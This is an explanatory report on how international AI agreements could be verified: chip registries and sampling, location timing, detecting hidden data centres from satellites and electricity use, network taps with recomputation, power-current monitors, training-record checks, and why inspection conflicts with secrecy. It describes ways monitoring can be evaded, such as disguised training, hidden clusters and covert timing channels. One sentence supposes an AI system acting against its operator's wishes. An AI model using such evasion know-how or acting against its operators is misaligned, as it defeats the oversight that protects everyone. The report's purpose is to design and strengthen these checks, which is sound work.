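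A registry would bring the records together, listing each chip's type, owner and location. Baker and colleagues think it could be enough for owners to declare their large clusters, but that listing individual chips would make checking easier. Owners would also declare which chips are at which site. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips, look for tampering and set up cameras to check that no chips leave. MIRI thinks such visits could start almost immediately with existing technology, if governments agreed to them.

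The last step is reconciliation, which means comparing the chips that should be present with those that are found. Epoch AI cites reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors in hardware worth $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, would make a very large cluster, but the gap does not show where they went. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

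For a whole country, the accounts might look like this (the numbers are invented, and every chip counts as one H100):

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000,000 |
| Made at home or imported | + 600,000 |
| Exported | − 50,000 |
| Scrapped | − 150,000 |
| Expected stock | 2,400,000 |
| Stock that inspectors find | 2,352,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 48,000 |

The gap of 48,000 chips is only 2% of the total, and careless record-keeping could explain it. But that many chips would fill nine clusters of 5,000, and Baker and colleagues count a cluster with thousands of chips as large-scale. To notice that one cluster of 5,000 was missing, inspectors would need a total accurate to within about 0.2%.

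Unlike plutonium powder, which can stick in pipes, chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can list exactly which ones are missing and who last had them. They can also check a random sample. If 5,000 of the 2.4 million chips were missing (one in 480), inspectors who looked for 1,100 chips picked at random from the registry would have a 90% chance of discovering that at least one was missing (1 − (479/480)^1100).

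However, sampling works well only if the records are accurate. If clerical mistakes had left another 2% of the chips recorded in the wrong place, the same sample would turn up about 22 mistakes and only two or three real losses, and inspectors would have to investigate them all. Sampling also cannot reveal chips that never entered the registry, so the opening stock is the most vulnerable number in the table. If China declared its chips, other governments would have to judge the declaration against estimates of smuggling that differ by more than a million H100-equivalents.

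### Asking a chip where it is

Between visits, timing a chip's replies to messages could help a verifier confirm its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A cheat can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. With several servers, the verifier can narrow down the region.

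Location checks can reveal that a chip has left the country without revealing which building it is in, which may make owners more willing to accept them. Scher and Thiergart explain that the weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who extracts it can have another device answer in the chip's place. Today's chips are not secure enough to stop a well-resourced state from extracting the key. Older chips would need an extra processor beside them. Location checks also do not show what a chip is computing.

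### Which IAEA tools could work for AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, matched 24 tools that the IAEA uses to possible AI versions. The ratings take account of technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, who would be willing to act and how long it would take. Krawec discusses three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
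|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source monitoring | A public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and similar information | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reporting | Companies publish more about their compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium | Companies have to be willing |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of all the hardware at a data centre | Low | It needs an authority that can demand the list |

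The IAEA's open-source system searches the web for nuclear news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts, and adds new items twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items for the countries they cover. The agency compares this material with states' reports and inspectors' findings. Krawec recommends that AI verification also combine these three kinds of information.

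The ratings mostly reflect how soon work could start, so a high rating does not mean a tool would reveal much. A database of public information would miss whatever a government kept out of public view. A national balance of chips would require the inventory, which has the lowest rating of the three.

### Searching for hidden sites

Satellites can photograph a data centre without its government's permission. The most telling feature is the cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten show how quickly it stops being distinctive as a site shrinks:

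| H100s | Power for the chips and servers | Cooling | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Odd for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, a computer program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed every one below. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images. But recognising a data centre in an image is easier than knowing where to look for one. Epoch AI, which maps American data centres from public sources, warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it may never hear of some sites below 100 MW. Its estimates of a site's cooling capacity, which help it work out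 how much computing happens there, can also be off by a factor of two in either direction.

Satellite images can also be used to check what companies say about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with public statements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Construction did not always match the announcements.

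A large site leaves other traces before it opens. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, which borrows its approach from anti-money-laundering work, lists building permits, new leases, requests for grid connections, job advertisements and water use. Each can have an innocent explanation, so the idea is to link them and look for suspicious combinations. This should work better in countries that publish such records.

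Electricity records can reveal smaller sites. Parshall's method resembles the IAEA's material balance. The power entering a local line should equal the total on customers' meters plus small losses, and any excess suggests an unrecorded user. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this approach, with about 9,000 measuring devices, to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such growers at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s with cooling. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%.

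An undeclared data centre can stand out even if its operator pays for the power, because AI training runs day and night while most businesses close. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. A cheat might therefore hide the chips at a site that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice the extra load if it were less than a fifth of the site's total. On that assumption, about fifty American industrial sites could each hide 20,000 H100s, and fewer than a thousand could each hide 2,048.

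It would take 2,048 H100s two years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. (Parshall assumes a low-precision number format, which makes the useful speed roughly double that in the earlier 10^26 example.) If inspectors visited 329 of the possible hosts each year, chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding the chips within those two years. They would be visiting nearly every possible host, but the United States already carries out about 30,000 workplace safety inspections a year. Splitting the chips among smaller sites would give inspectors many more places to search, but also more chances to find some of them.

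These figures are based on the assumptions that inspectors always recognise the chips when they visit the right site, that the cheater does not generate power off the grid, and that the meters are honest. A government policing its own companies can trust its meters, but a foreign inspector looking for a secret state project cannot, because the suspected state controls the grid. Parshall's results are therefore more encouraging for domestic enforcement than for a treaty between rivals.

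The remaining option is intelligence agencies, which can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six possible layers of verification, and treat satellite images and public information only as supplements. But they are unsure how effective intelligence would be, and other countries may be unable to check what an agency claims to have found.

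### Could a determined state still hide a cluster?

A state could start diverting chips before an agreement begins, when there is no registry to evade. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, studied this possibility for its plan to delay superintelligent AI until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes. The project estimated that if China competently diverted chips starting a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate is quoted in the discussion under the project's post *Additional research for Plan A*.

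The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents because the scenario assumes a far larger world stock of AI chips than today's. Even a tiny share of that stock would be hundreds of times what Baker and colleagues call large-scale. The median does not account for the chance that somebody finds the project later. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could improve the analysis considerably.

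Koopmanschap and Barten start from the stock of AI chips that exists today. They expect that further research could trace most of the chips without a known owner, leaving about a million untraced. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. They think concealing 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

The usual reply is that a cheat would have to evade every means of detection at once. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that if the parties located nearly all existing chips on the first day, few would be left to hide. The secret project would then have to escape whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and foreign intelligence. It would also need staff to maintain its chips. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one repair by a technician each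 year, or about 1,250 repairs a year for a cluster of 20,000.

Suppose four sources of evidence each had a 30% chance of exposing the project. If they were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But one deception can defeat several sources. Chips left out of the registry will not show up as missing at the next inventory, and a state that controls its grid can falsify the electricity records along with the site declarations. If the four sources were equivalent to only two independent ones, the chance would fall to 51%. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as a defector's testimony, therefore helps more than adding another database built from the same declarations.

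The risk from a hidden cluster can shrink or grow over time. If inspectors track all new chips, the cluster cannot easily grow, and it falls behind as others install better hardware. Every extra month also gives somebody another chance to reveal it. But better algorithms let the same chips do more.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the gain from cheating and the penalty for getting caught. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory, that cheating is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If the gain and the penalty are equal, a detection chance above 50% is enough to deter. If a secret frontier model would be worth nine times the penalty, the chance has to exceed 90%. Governments can therefore make up for imperfect detection with heavier penalties, if the cheat believes they would impose them.

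Governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Each side's number was a political judgement about acceptable uncertainty, which seismology could not settle. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have needed inspectors.

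## Checking what a declared data centre has computed

Once inspectors have counted the chips at a site, they still need to find out what the chips have been doing. Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do this without showing the operator's data to the verifier. It assumes the hardest case, in which the operator and the verifier are rival states with highly skilled hackers. Cankaya published this draft so that engineers and policy specialists could point out its mistakes.

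### Following one request

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request travels along a fibre-optic cable to a group of AI servers, which compute a reply and send it back along the same cable. In Cankaya's design, the servers have no other connection to the outside world.

A network tap on the cable copies everything that passes, including other customers' requests, file transfers and engineers' logins. It divides the stream into small batches, without separating individual requests, and computes a hash of each batch. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can work out the data from its hash.

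The hashes leave the building on a fibre that splits, so the operator and the verifier receive and store the same hashes. The operator also computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else. It keeps the traffic and a log of which hashes belong to which piece of work. The hashes are cryptographic commitments, because the operator can no longer alter its records without creating a mismatch with the verifier's hashes.

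Some time later, the verifier picks a random sample of hashes, and the contract request happens to be among them. The operator has to load the matching records into a secure group of computers inside the data centre, which the next section describes. These computers then:

1. hash the records again and compare the results with the stored hashes;
2. reassemble the request and the reply, and check them against the operator's log;
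3. run the request through the declared model, with the declared settings, to see whether it gives the same reply;
4. check whether the work followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.

The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply computers, which carry out these steps separately. A result leaves the building only if their results match. If nothing is wrong, the verifier learns only which hashes passed.

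Because the operator keeps the records, the verifier can also recheck old ones with better software. Anyone cheating would have to guess what future software could detect.

### What a failed check means

The operator fails the check outright if it can't produce the records or if the records don't match the stored hashes. It is responsible for keeping the records, and an honest operator can guard against disk failure by making copies.

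If the records match but the recomputed reply differs, the cause is less clear. The operator may have run another model or given false settings, but a technical fault could also explain the difference. Cankaya proposes that the parties investigate.

If the checking computers disagree with each other, no result leaves the building and the parties investigate. The cause may be a faulty or rigged checking computer rather than the operator's conduct. A computer could also be rigged to leak information through its failures, one bit per failure, so the parties would agree beforehand how many failures to tolerate.

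### How many records to sample

Recomputing everything would take roughly as much computing as the original work. A random sample is much cheaper and, as with New START's missile inspections, a cheat can't know what the verifier will pick. If a fraction f of the records are violations and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Here (1 − f)^n is the chance that every sampled record is clean. If 0.1% of records are violations, 3,000 samples give 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. Cankaya's other results show how quickly the chance rises:

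| Records sampled | Chance of a catch if 1% are violations | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.99% |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the site, so 3,000 samples are enough whether a site handles a million requests a day or billions. But at a large site, even a small percentage can be a lot of requests. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of those is 17 million.

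Sampling therefore suits rules that a cheat would have to break many times. Training a model in secret takes sustained work, which leaves many false records. But a single request for help with a nerve agent leaves only one, and 3,000 samples from that day would have about a one in six million chance of including it.

### Innocent mismatches

The same formula applies to honest mistakes. Suppose a site breaks no rules, but 0.1% of its records fail recomputation because of software faults or memory errors. A verifier who samples 3,000 records should expect about three mismatches and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An alarm triggered by the first mismatch would flag this honest site as often as a site where 0.1% of records were violations and nothing malfunctioned.

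A verifier who knows the normal rate of mismatches can set the alarm higher. Suppose a cheating site has the same 0.1% of innocent mismatches plus 0.1% of violations, so that 3,000 samples turn up six mismatches on average. If the alarm goes off at seven, the honest site triggers it about 3% of the time and the cheating site only 39%. With 30,000 samples, the honest site averages 30 mismatches and the cheating site 60. An alarm set at 41 would still flag the honest site about 3% of the time but would catch the cheating site more than 99% of the time. This method works only if both sides agree on the normal rate, and a cheat would want that rate to look high.

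Taking more samples doesn't explain any particular mismatch, however, because cheating, a memory error and a mistake by the auditing software can all produce the same result. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the parties routinely blame malfunctions, cheating can pass as a malfunction. If they treat every mismatch as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

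Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common. Cankaya also recommends that the parties agree on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends in a finding of error or malice, but the working paper doesn't specify them. This is a serious gap because the rest of the design depends on what happens after a mismatch.

Rules about which models a site may run are easier to enforce by sampling than rules about what people may do with them. There is a definite answer to whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation helped somebody commit fraud takes judgement, and the AI programs that Cankaya suggests for screening records will sometimes get it wrong.

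### When detection deters

Cankaya assumes that a state which breaks an agreement wants to keep its breach secret. From research in cryptography, the working paper takes the condition for deterring such a cheat:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

With a 95% chance of detection, the cost has to be just over 1.05 times the gain. With a 50% chance, it has to be more than twice the gain. (Parshall's version is slightly easier to satisfy, because it assumes that a cheat who gets caught also loses the gain.)

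Repeated audits help in the same way as independent sources of evidence about hidden sites. If each audit had only a 10% chance of exposing a secret project, thirty independent audits would have a 96% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9^30).

The attribution problem weakens deterrence, because a cheat loses little from a mismatch that the other parties accept as a malfunction. Suppose audits find evidence of a violation 95% of the time, but the parties blame the operator in only a third of those cases. The chance that a violator is both detected and blamed is then about 32%, so the penalty must be more than three times the gain from cheating to deter it.

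The condition also assumes that whoever breaks the rule fears the consequences. That may not be true of an AI system acting against its operator's wishes, or of a government that expects secret AI work to put it beyond punishment.

### Where the taps go

A large data centre has a network that connects it to the outside world and faster internal networks that connect its chips to each other and to storage. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the boundary would add less than 0.01% to the cost of building the site, which is under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the internal networks would add about 0.2% to 1.5%, or $20 million to $150 million, and would probably have to record random samples because the chips exchange so much data. Neither figure looks prohibitive, and similar equipment already records trading at the German stock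 exchange.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that taps at the boundary make it harder to get the results of an undeclared computation out unnoticed. The taps don't prevent the computation itself. Network traffic has spare fields and small variations in timing that could carry hidden messages. The paper's proposed device removes the timing variations and overwrites the spare fields with random numbers that the operator and the verifier generate together, so that neither can choose them.

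Guards and inspectors must also confirm that no other cable or transmitter connects the servers to the outside world. As a second safeguard, taps on the internal networks could record the data that chips exchange when they train a model together.

### Recomputing results that vary slightly

The same model can give different answers to the same request, even with the same settings. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculations can affect the result. To three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 is 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once. Occasionally a small difference leads the model to choose a different word, and the rest of the reply may then diverge.

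*DiFR* (2025) treats this as a statistical problem. The operator declares the model, the precision of its numbers, the settings that control how it chooses words, and the seed for its random number generator. The verifier runs the request and reply through that model together, which takes less computing than generating the reply again, and measures how far the reply departs from what the declared set-up would have produced. Small departures are consistent with rounding differences from an honest operator, while larger ones suggest that the operator used a different model, less precise numbers or other settings.

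Wherever the verifier sets the threshold for flagging deviations, some will go unnoticed. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that with existing prototypes, about 1% of a server's output could come from an undeclared model without arousing suspicion.

Cankaya's method reproduces the rounding exactly. The operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while a model is serving users. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, with a program that imitates the order of the original chip's calculations. The program is a proof of concept and is not yet efficient. Operators would also have to keep their work reproducible through every software update.

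Two companies are testing verification on real hardware, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster as a testbed, where a government-funded team of attackers tests the verification methods. The team has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

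Amodo describes the design of both projects but gives no results. One of the most useful results would be the rate of innocent mismatches during ordinary work, because it determines how many samples a verifier needs and how often the verifier would accuse an honest operator. Even a good result would need repeating at a larger scale, since a frontier data centre has many thousands of chips.

### Power meters and compute accounting

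Some methods don't need the operator's data. A sensor clamped around a power cable can measure the current, which changes with the work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried this on one H200, recording the current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, running a small language model, training one or doing other work.

Kimpson gave a program only recordings of the declared work, idling and inference, and the program raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings. On the day of the main test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In separate recordings of training disguised in several other ways, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows.

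The false-alarm figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. With so little inference, Kimpson can't rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour during inference. The experiment also used only one chip and a tiny model, and the disguises weren't designed to defeat this program.

The method depends on a good recording of normal work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice at once. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training. Kimpson concludes that a lack of alarms is not evidence that the monitor works. The verifier should supervise the recording, spread it over several days, and later run a known training job to check that it triggers the alarm.

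An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards.

A program that has learned from examples of both training and inference can distinguish the two, but it may fail on disguises that weren't in its examples. Kimpson describes two earlier programs of this kind, which were right 97% and 98% of the time in ordinary tests. When training was disguised in some unfamiliar ways, one program detected only 43% of it and the other between 48% and 88%, although adding another test raised the second program's figure to at least 98%.

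Metering a whole site takes far fewer sensors. During large-scale training, a site's power use rises and falls about once a second, because the chips calculate together and then use less power while they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

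A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Judging a whole day at once works better. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises and, over a day, still detected at least 87% of runs using the most effective one, with false alarms on 0.1% of runs. In small experiments, that disguise raised the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93% to 267%. These results are promising, but nobody has yet confirmed them with measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

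Compute accounting applies the IAEA's material balance to chip-hours:

unexplained chip-hours = capacity − declared work − idle time

A site with 10,000 chips has a capacity of 240,000 chip-hours a day. Suppose recomputed samples indicate that the declared work needed 216,000 chip-hours, and the chips were idle for another 12,000. The remaining 12,000 chip-hours, or 5% of capacity, could keep 500 chips busy all day. Inefficient software or undeclared work could account for the gap. Kimpson reports that combining power readings with recomputation considerably narrows the range of possible hidden work.

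A verifier can account for memory in a similar way. It fills a server's memory with random data and asks for pieces of it at unpredictable times. If the server returns them quickly enough, it must be holding the data, which leaves no room for an undeclared model. Cankaya expects filling the working memory of a group of chips to take tens of minutes, and filling their disks to take hours. The chips can't do their normal work during that time.

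Cankaya doubts that totals such as the share of compute used for training are enough to check compliance with most rules, so the working paper's design records every computation. Power meters could still serve as an early warning, showing the verifier where to take more samples.

### Security features inside chips

Chips could also produce the evidence themselves. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program it is running. In principle, this is more direct than inferring the program from network traffic or power use.

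The verifier has to trust the chip, but a rival government might have influenced its design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single way of checking for this is good enough against a highly capable state. Some forms of sabotage are almost invisible even under an electron microscope, and a software update can't fix them. Cankaya adds that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

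For this reason, Cankaya's design lets each side use its own computers and compare the results. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones, such as glass fibre splitters, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. Security features in chips may be more useful within one country, where the regulator and the companies can more easily agree to trust the manufacturer.

### Training records that a verifier can partly re-run

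Many proposals for checking training build on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model). Shavit suggested that chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and that developers keep a detailed record of each training run. An inspector who found a fingerprint on a chip would ask for the record that explained it.

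The record would contain checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals) and list the data used between them. To test one stretch of the run, the verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training steps with the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 20 of them. If the developer falsified 10% of the stretches, the verifier has an 88% chance of picking at least one falsified stretch (1 − 0.9^20). If forbidden data appeared in only one stretch, the chance of picking it is 2%.

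Researchers have since tried to reduce the work these checks require. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to adapt a model. The company divides the model into blocks of layers and hashes the intermediate results that pass between blocks. The customer can ask to check one block over a few training steps. Matching the hashes shows that nobody changed the records afterwards, but only repeating the calculation shows that the company did it honestly.

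Rounding is a problem here too, because different hardware gives slightly different results and each training step builds on the last. *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares gradients, which tell the training program how to adjust the weights. It accepts differences within the range that experiments have found to be normal between types of hardware.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that developers could use zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts about a frontier training run. They point out that governments which regulate models by training compute currently have to rely on the figures developers report.

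These methods test only the records a developer supplies, so a verifier would still need taps, power meters or compute accounting to look for training the developer left out.

### Whether to start with inference

Researchers disagree about whether to build checks for inference or for training first. The two kinds of check need different evidence:

| | The site runs only inference | Training stays within agreed limits |
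|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Requests and replies | Checkpoints, data and training steps |
| Placement of taps | Around groups of a few hundred chips | Around a whole cluster, or on its internal networks |
| Recomputation | Exact for one small model | Harder, because each step depends on earlier ones |
| Main gap | Inference can contribute to training elsewhere | Developers can improve a model outside the recorded run |

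Cankaya would begin with a pilot that covers only inference. Inference traffic is mostly text, which takes up far less space than the data chips exchange during training, and the verifier can recompute each request separately. Until training checks are ready, the parties could test finished models before approving them for use.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that existing prototypes of such checks would probably not slow training much. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, and much of the computing goes into generating its attempts, which is a form of inference. A country with a small hidden data centre might therefore use inference at its monitored sites to help train a new model.

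According to the essay, verifiers could probably slow training that uses current methods with any one of three improvements: accounting for more than 95% of a site's computing, wiping its memory every few minutes, or recomputing outputs much more precisely than they can now. A later, more hopeful note says that developing these measures at short notice looks feasible, and that prototypes of some would probably appear within months. Even so, the measures might stop working if developers had enough time to invent training methods that need less communication.

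Imperfect inference checks can still be useful, because hidden sites limit what any check on known sites can achieve. If 0.1% of the world's compute is hidden, slowing training on the monitored chips by more than a factor of 1,000 has little benefit, because beyond that point the hidden chips would do most of the training. If the hidden share is 1.4%, the top of the AI Futures Project's range, that factor falls to about 70.

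The choice also depends on what the agreement restricts. If it stops all frontier training, members mainly need to show that their known sites run only inference. If it allows training up to a limit, inference checks can't show whether a permitted run stayed within that limit, so members would need training records from the start. Starting with inference makes engineering sense because exact recomputation already works there on a small scale. But until verifiers can account for nearly all of a site's computing, governments shouldn't treat evidence of genuine inference as proof that the site isn't contributing to training.

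## Keeping secrets while allowing checks

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre, or reruns some of its work, can learn much more than whether the operator followed a rule. Counting idle chips shows the inspector how much spare computing a country could mobilise in a crisis, and rerunning a request requires access to the model weights. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this side effect of inspection is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons.

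### Why some agreements are impossible

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might build arms and another wants to make sure it doesn't. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. But if inspections reveal too much, the inspecting state may do better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned in a war or an arms race. The security requirement is that inspections reveal too little for this to happen. The two requirements set a minimum and a maximum for openness. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection can satisfy both.

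A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the inspected state would gain 60 from a successful breach and lose 100 if it were caught. To deter cheating, 100 × t must be more than 60, where t is the chance of detection, so t must be above 60%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 40 to the inspecting state, and that inspections give it secrets worth 50 × t if it breaks the agreement. The inspecting state will keep its word as long as 50 × t is no more than 40, so t can't exceed 80%. Any chance of detection between 60% and 80% meets both conditions.

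If the inspected sites also hold military secrets, the same inspections reveal information worth 100 × t. The maximum then falls to 40%, and the agreement becomes impossible even though both states would benefit from it. A penalty of 200 would make the agreement possible again by lowering the minimum to 30%. An inspection method that revealed half as much secret information would also make it possible.

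In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always reach an agreement if inspections leaked nothing useful, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could safely open everything, so the inspecting state would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. This is encouraging for AI, where a secret lead could be very valuable. But the model treats weapons purely as a cost, and it leaves out what is lost when an agreement restricts useful civilian activity, as many limits on AI would.

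Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of its Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but captured recordings of Iraqi meetings support the explanation that Saddam was protecting himself. The further claim that inspections that were safer for him would have prevented the 2003 war is harder to test.

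Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The head of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Governments did agree to limit battleships, because spies and newspapers could watch them being built, so no government had to let inspectors in.

The INF Treaty shows how changing the verification method can save an agreement. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept them at its own secret sites. It later proposed monitoring a single missile factory, with a sensor that identified banned missiles but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones.

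The arms races in these three periods account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The conflict between openness and security has therefore affected some very large arms races, but three selected periods can't show how often it was the decisive obstacle.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a closer look exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

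| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

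Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of similar appearance and many uses the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone and consider the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. They suggest rules on what states do with AI instead, because outsiders can observe the effects, but other states could respond only after the damage was done.

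This forecast may be too pessimistic about rules on computing power. The study leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it doesn't test whether states could agree to limit AI chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. These clusters are industrial sites that outsiders can find, but the same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers and intelligence agencies.

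Military and civilian technologies can also become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles. The United States demanded inspections of both, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and distinct, so the United States stopped asking for inspections. Governments could deliberately create a similar separation for AI by keeping military work, public chatbots and frontier training in different buildings. Operators would lose some flexibility, but inspectors could visit one kind of site without seeing the others.

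### Three inspections or seven

Even when some level of inspection would suit both sides, they may not agree on it. In the 1963 test-ban talks, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have given some reassurance, but they could also have been used to spy. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

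Daley points out that the uncertainty also helped opponents of a ban. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity, though this was difficult and risked leaving other evidence. Opponents could assume the easiest conditions for cheating and refuse to accept any remaining risk. Daley expects the same argument over how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to catch.

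Daley's main claim is that better analysis can make agreement harder. Software that finds a forbidden training run in a mass of records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, by combining a series of brief compliance reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. The inspected state must also consider what future software could extract from data the verifier keeps. It therefore shares less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to ask for more access.

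Suppose, in the earlier example, that new software raises the chance of detection by a quarter and the value of leaked secrets by half. The leak for each point of detection then grows by a fifth (1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2), from 50 × t to 60 × t, and the maximum falls from 80% to 67%. An agreement is still possible. If the software instead doubled the value of the leaks, with the same gain in detection, the maximum would fall to 50%, below the minimum of 60%, and no agreement would be possible. Daley gives no measurements of which effect is larger for AI, so this remains a risk to test for.

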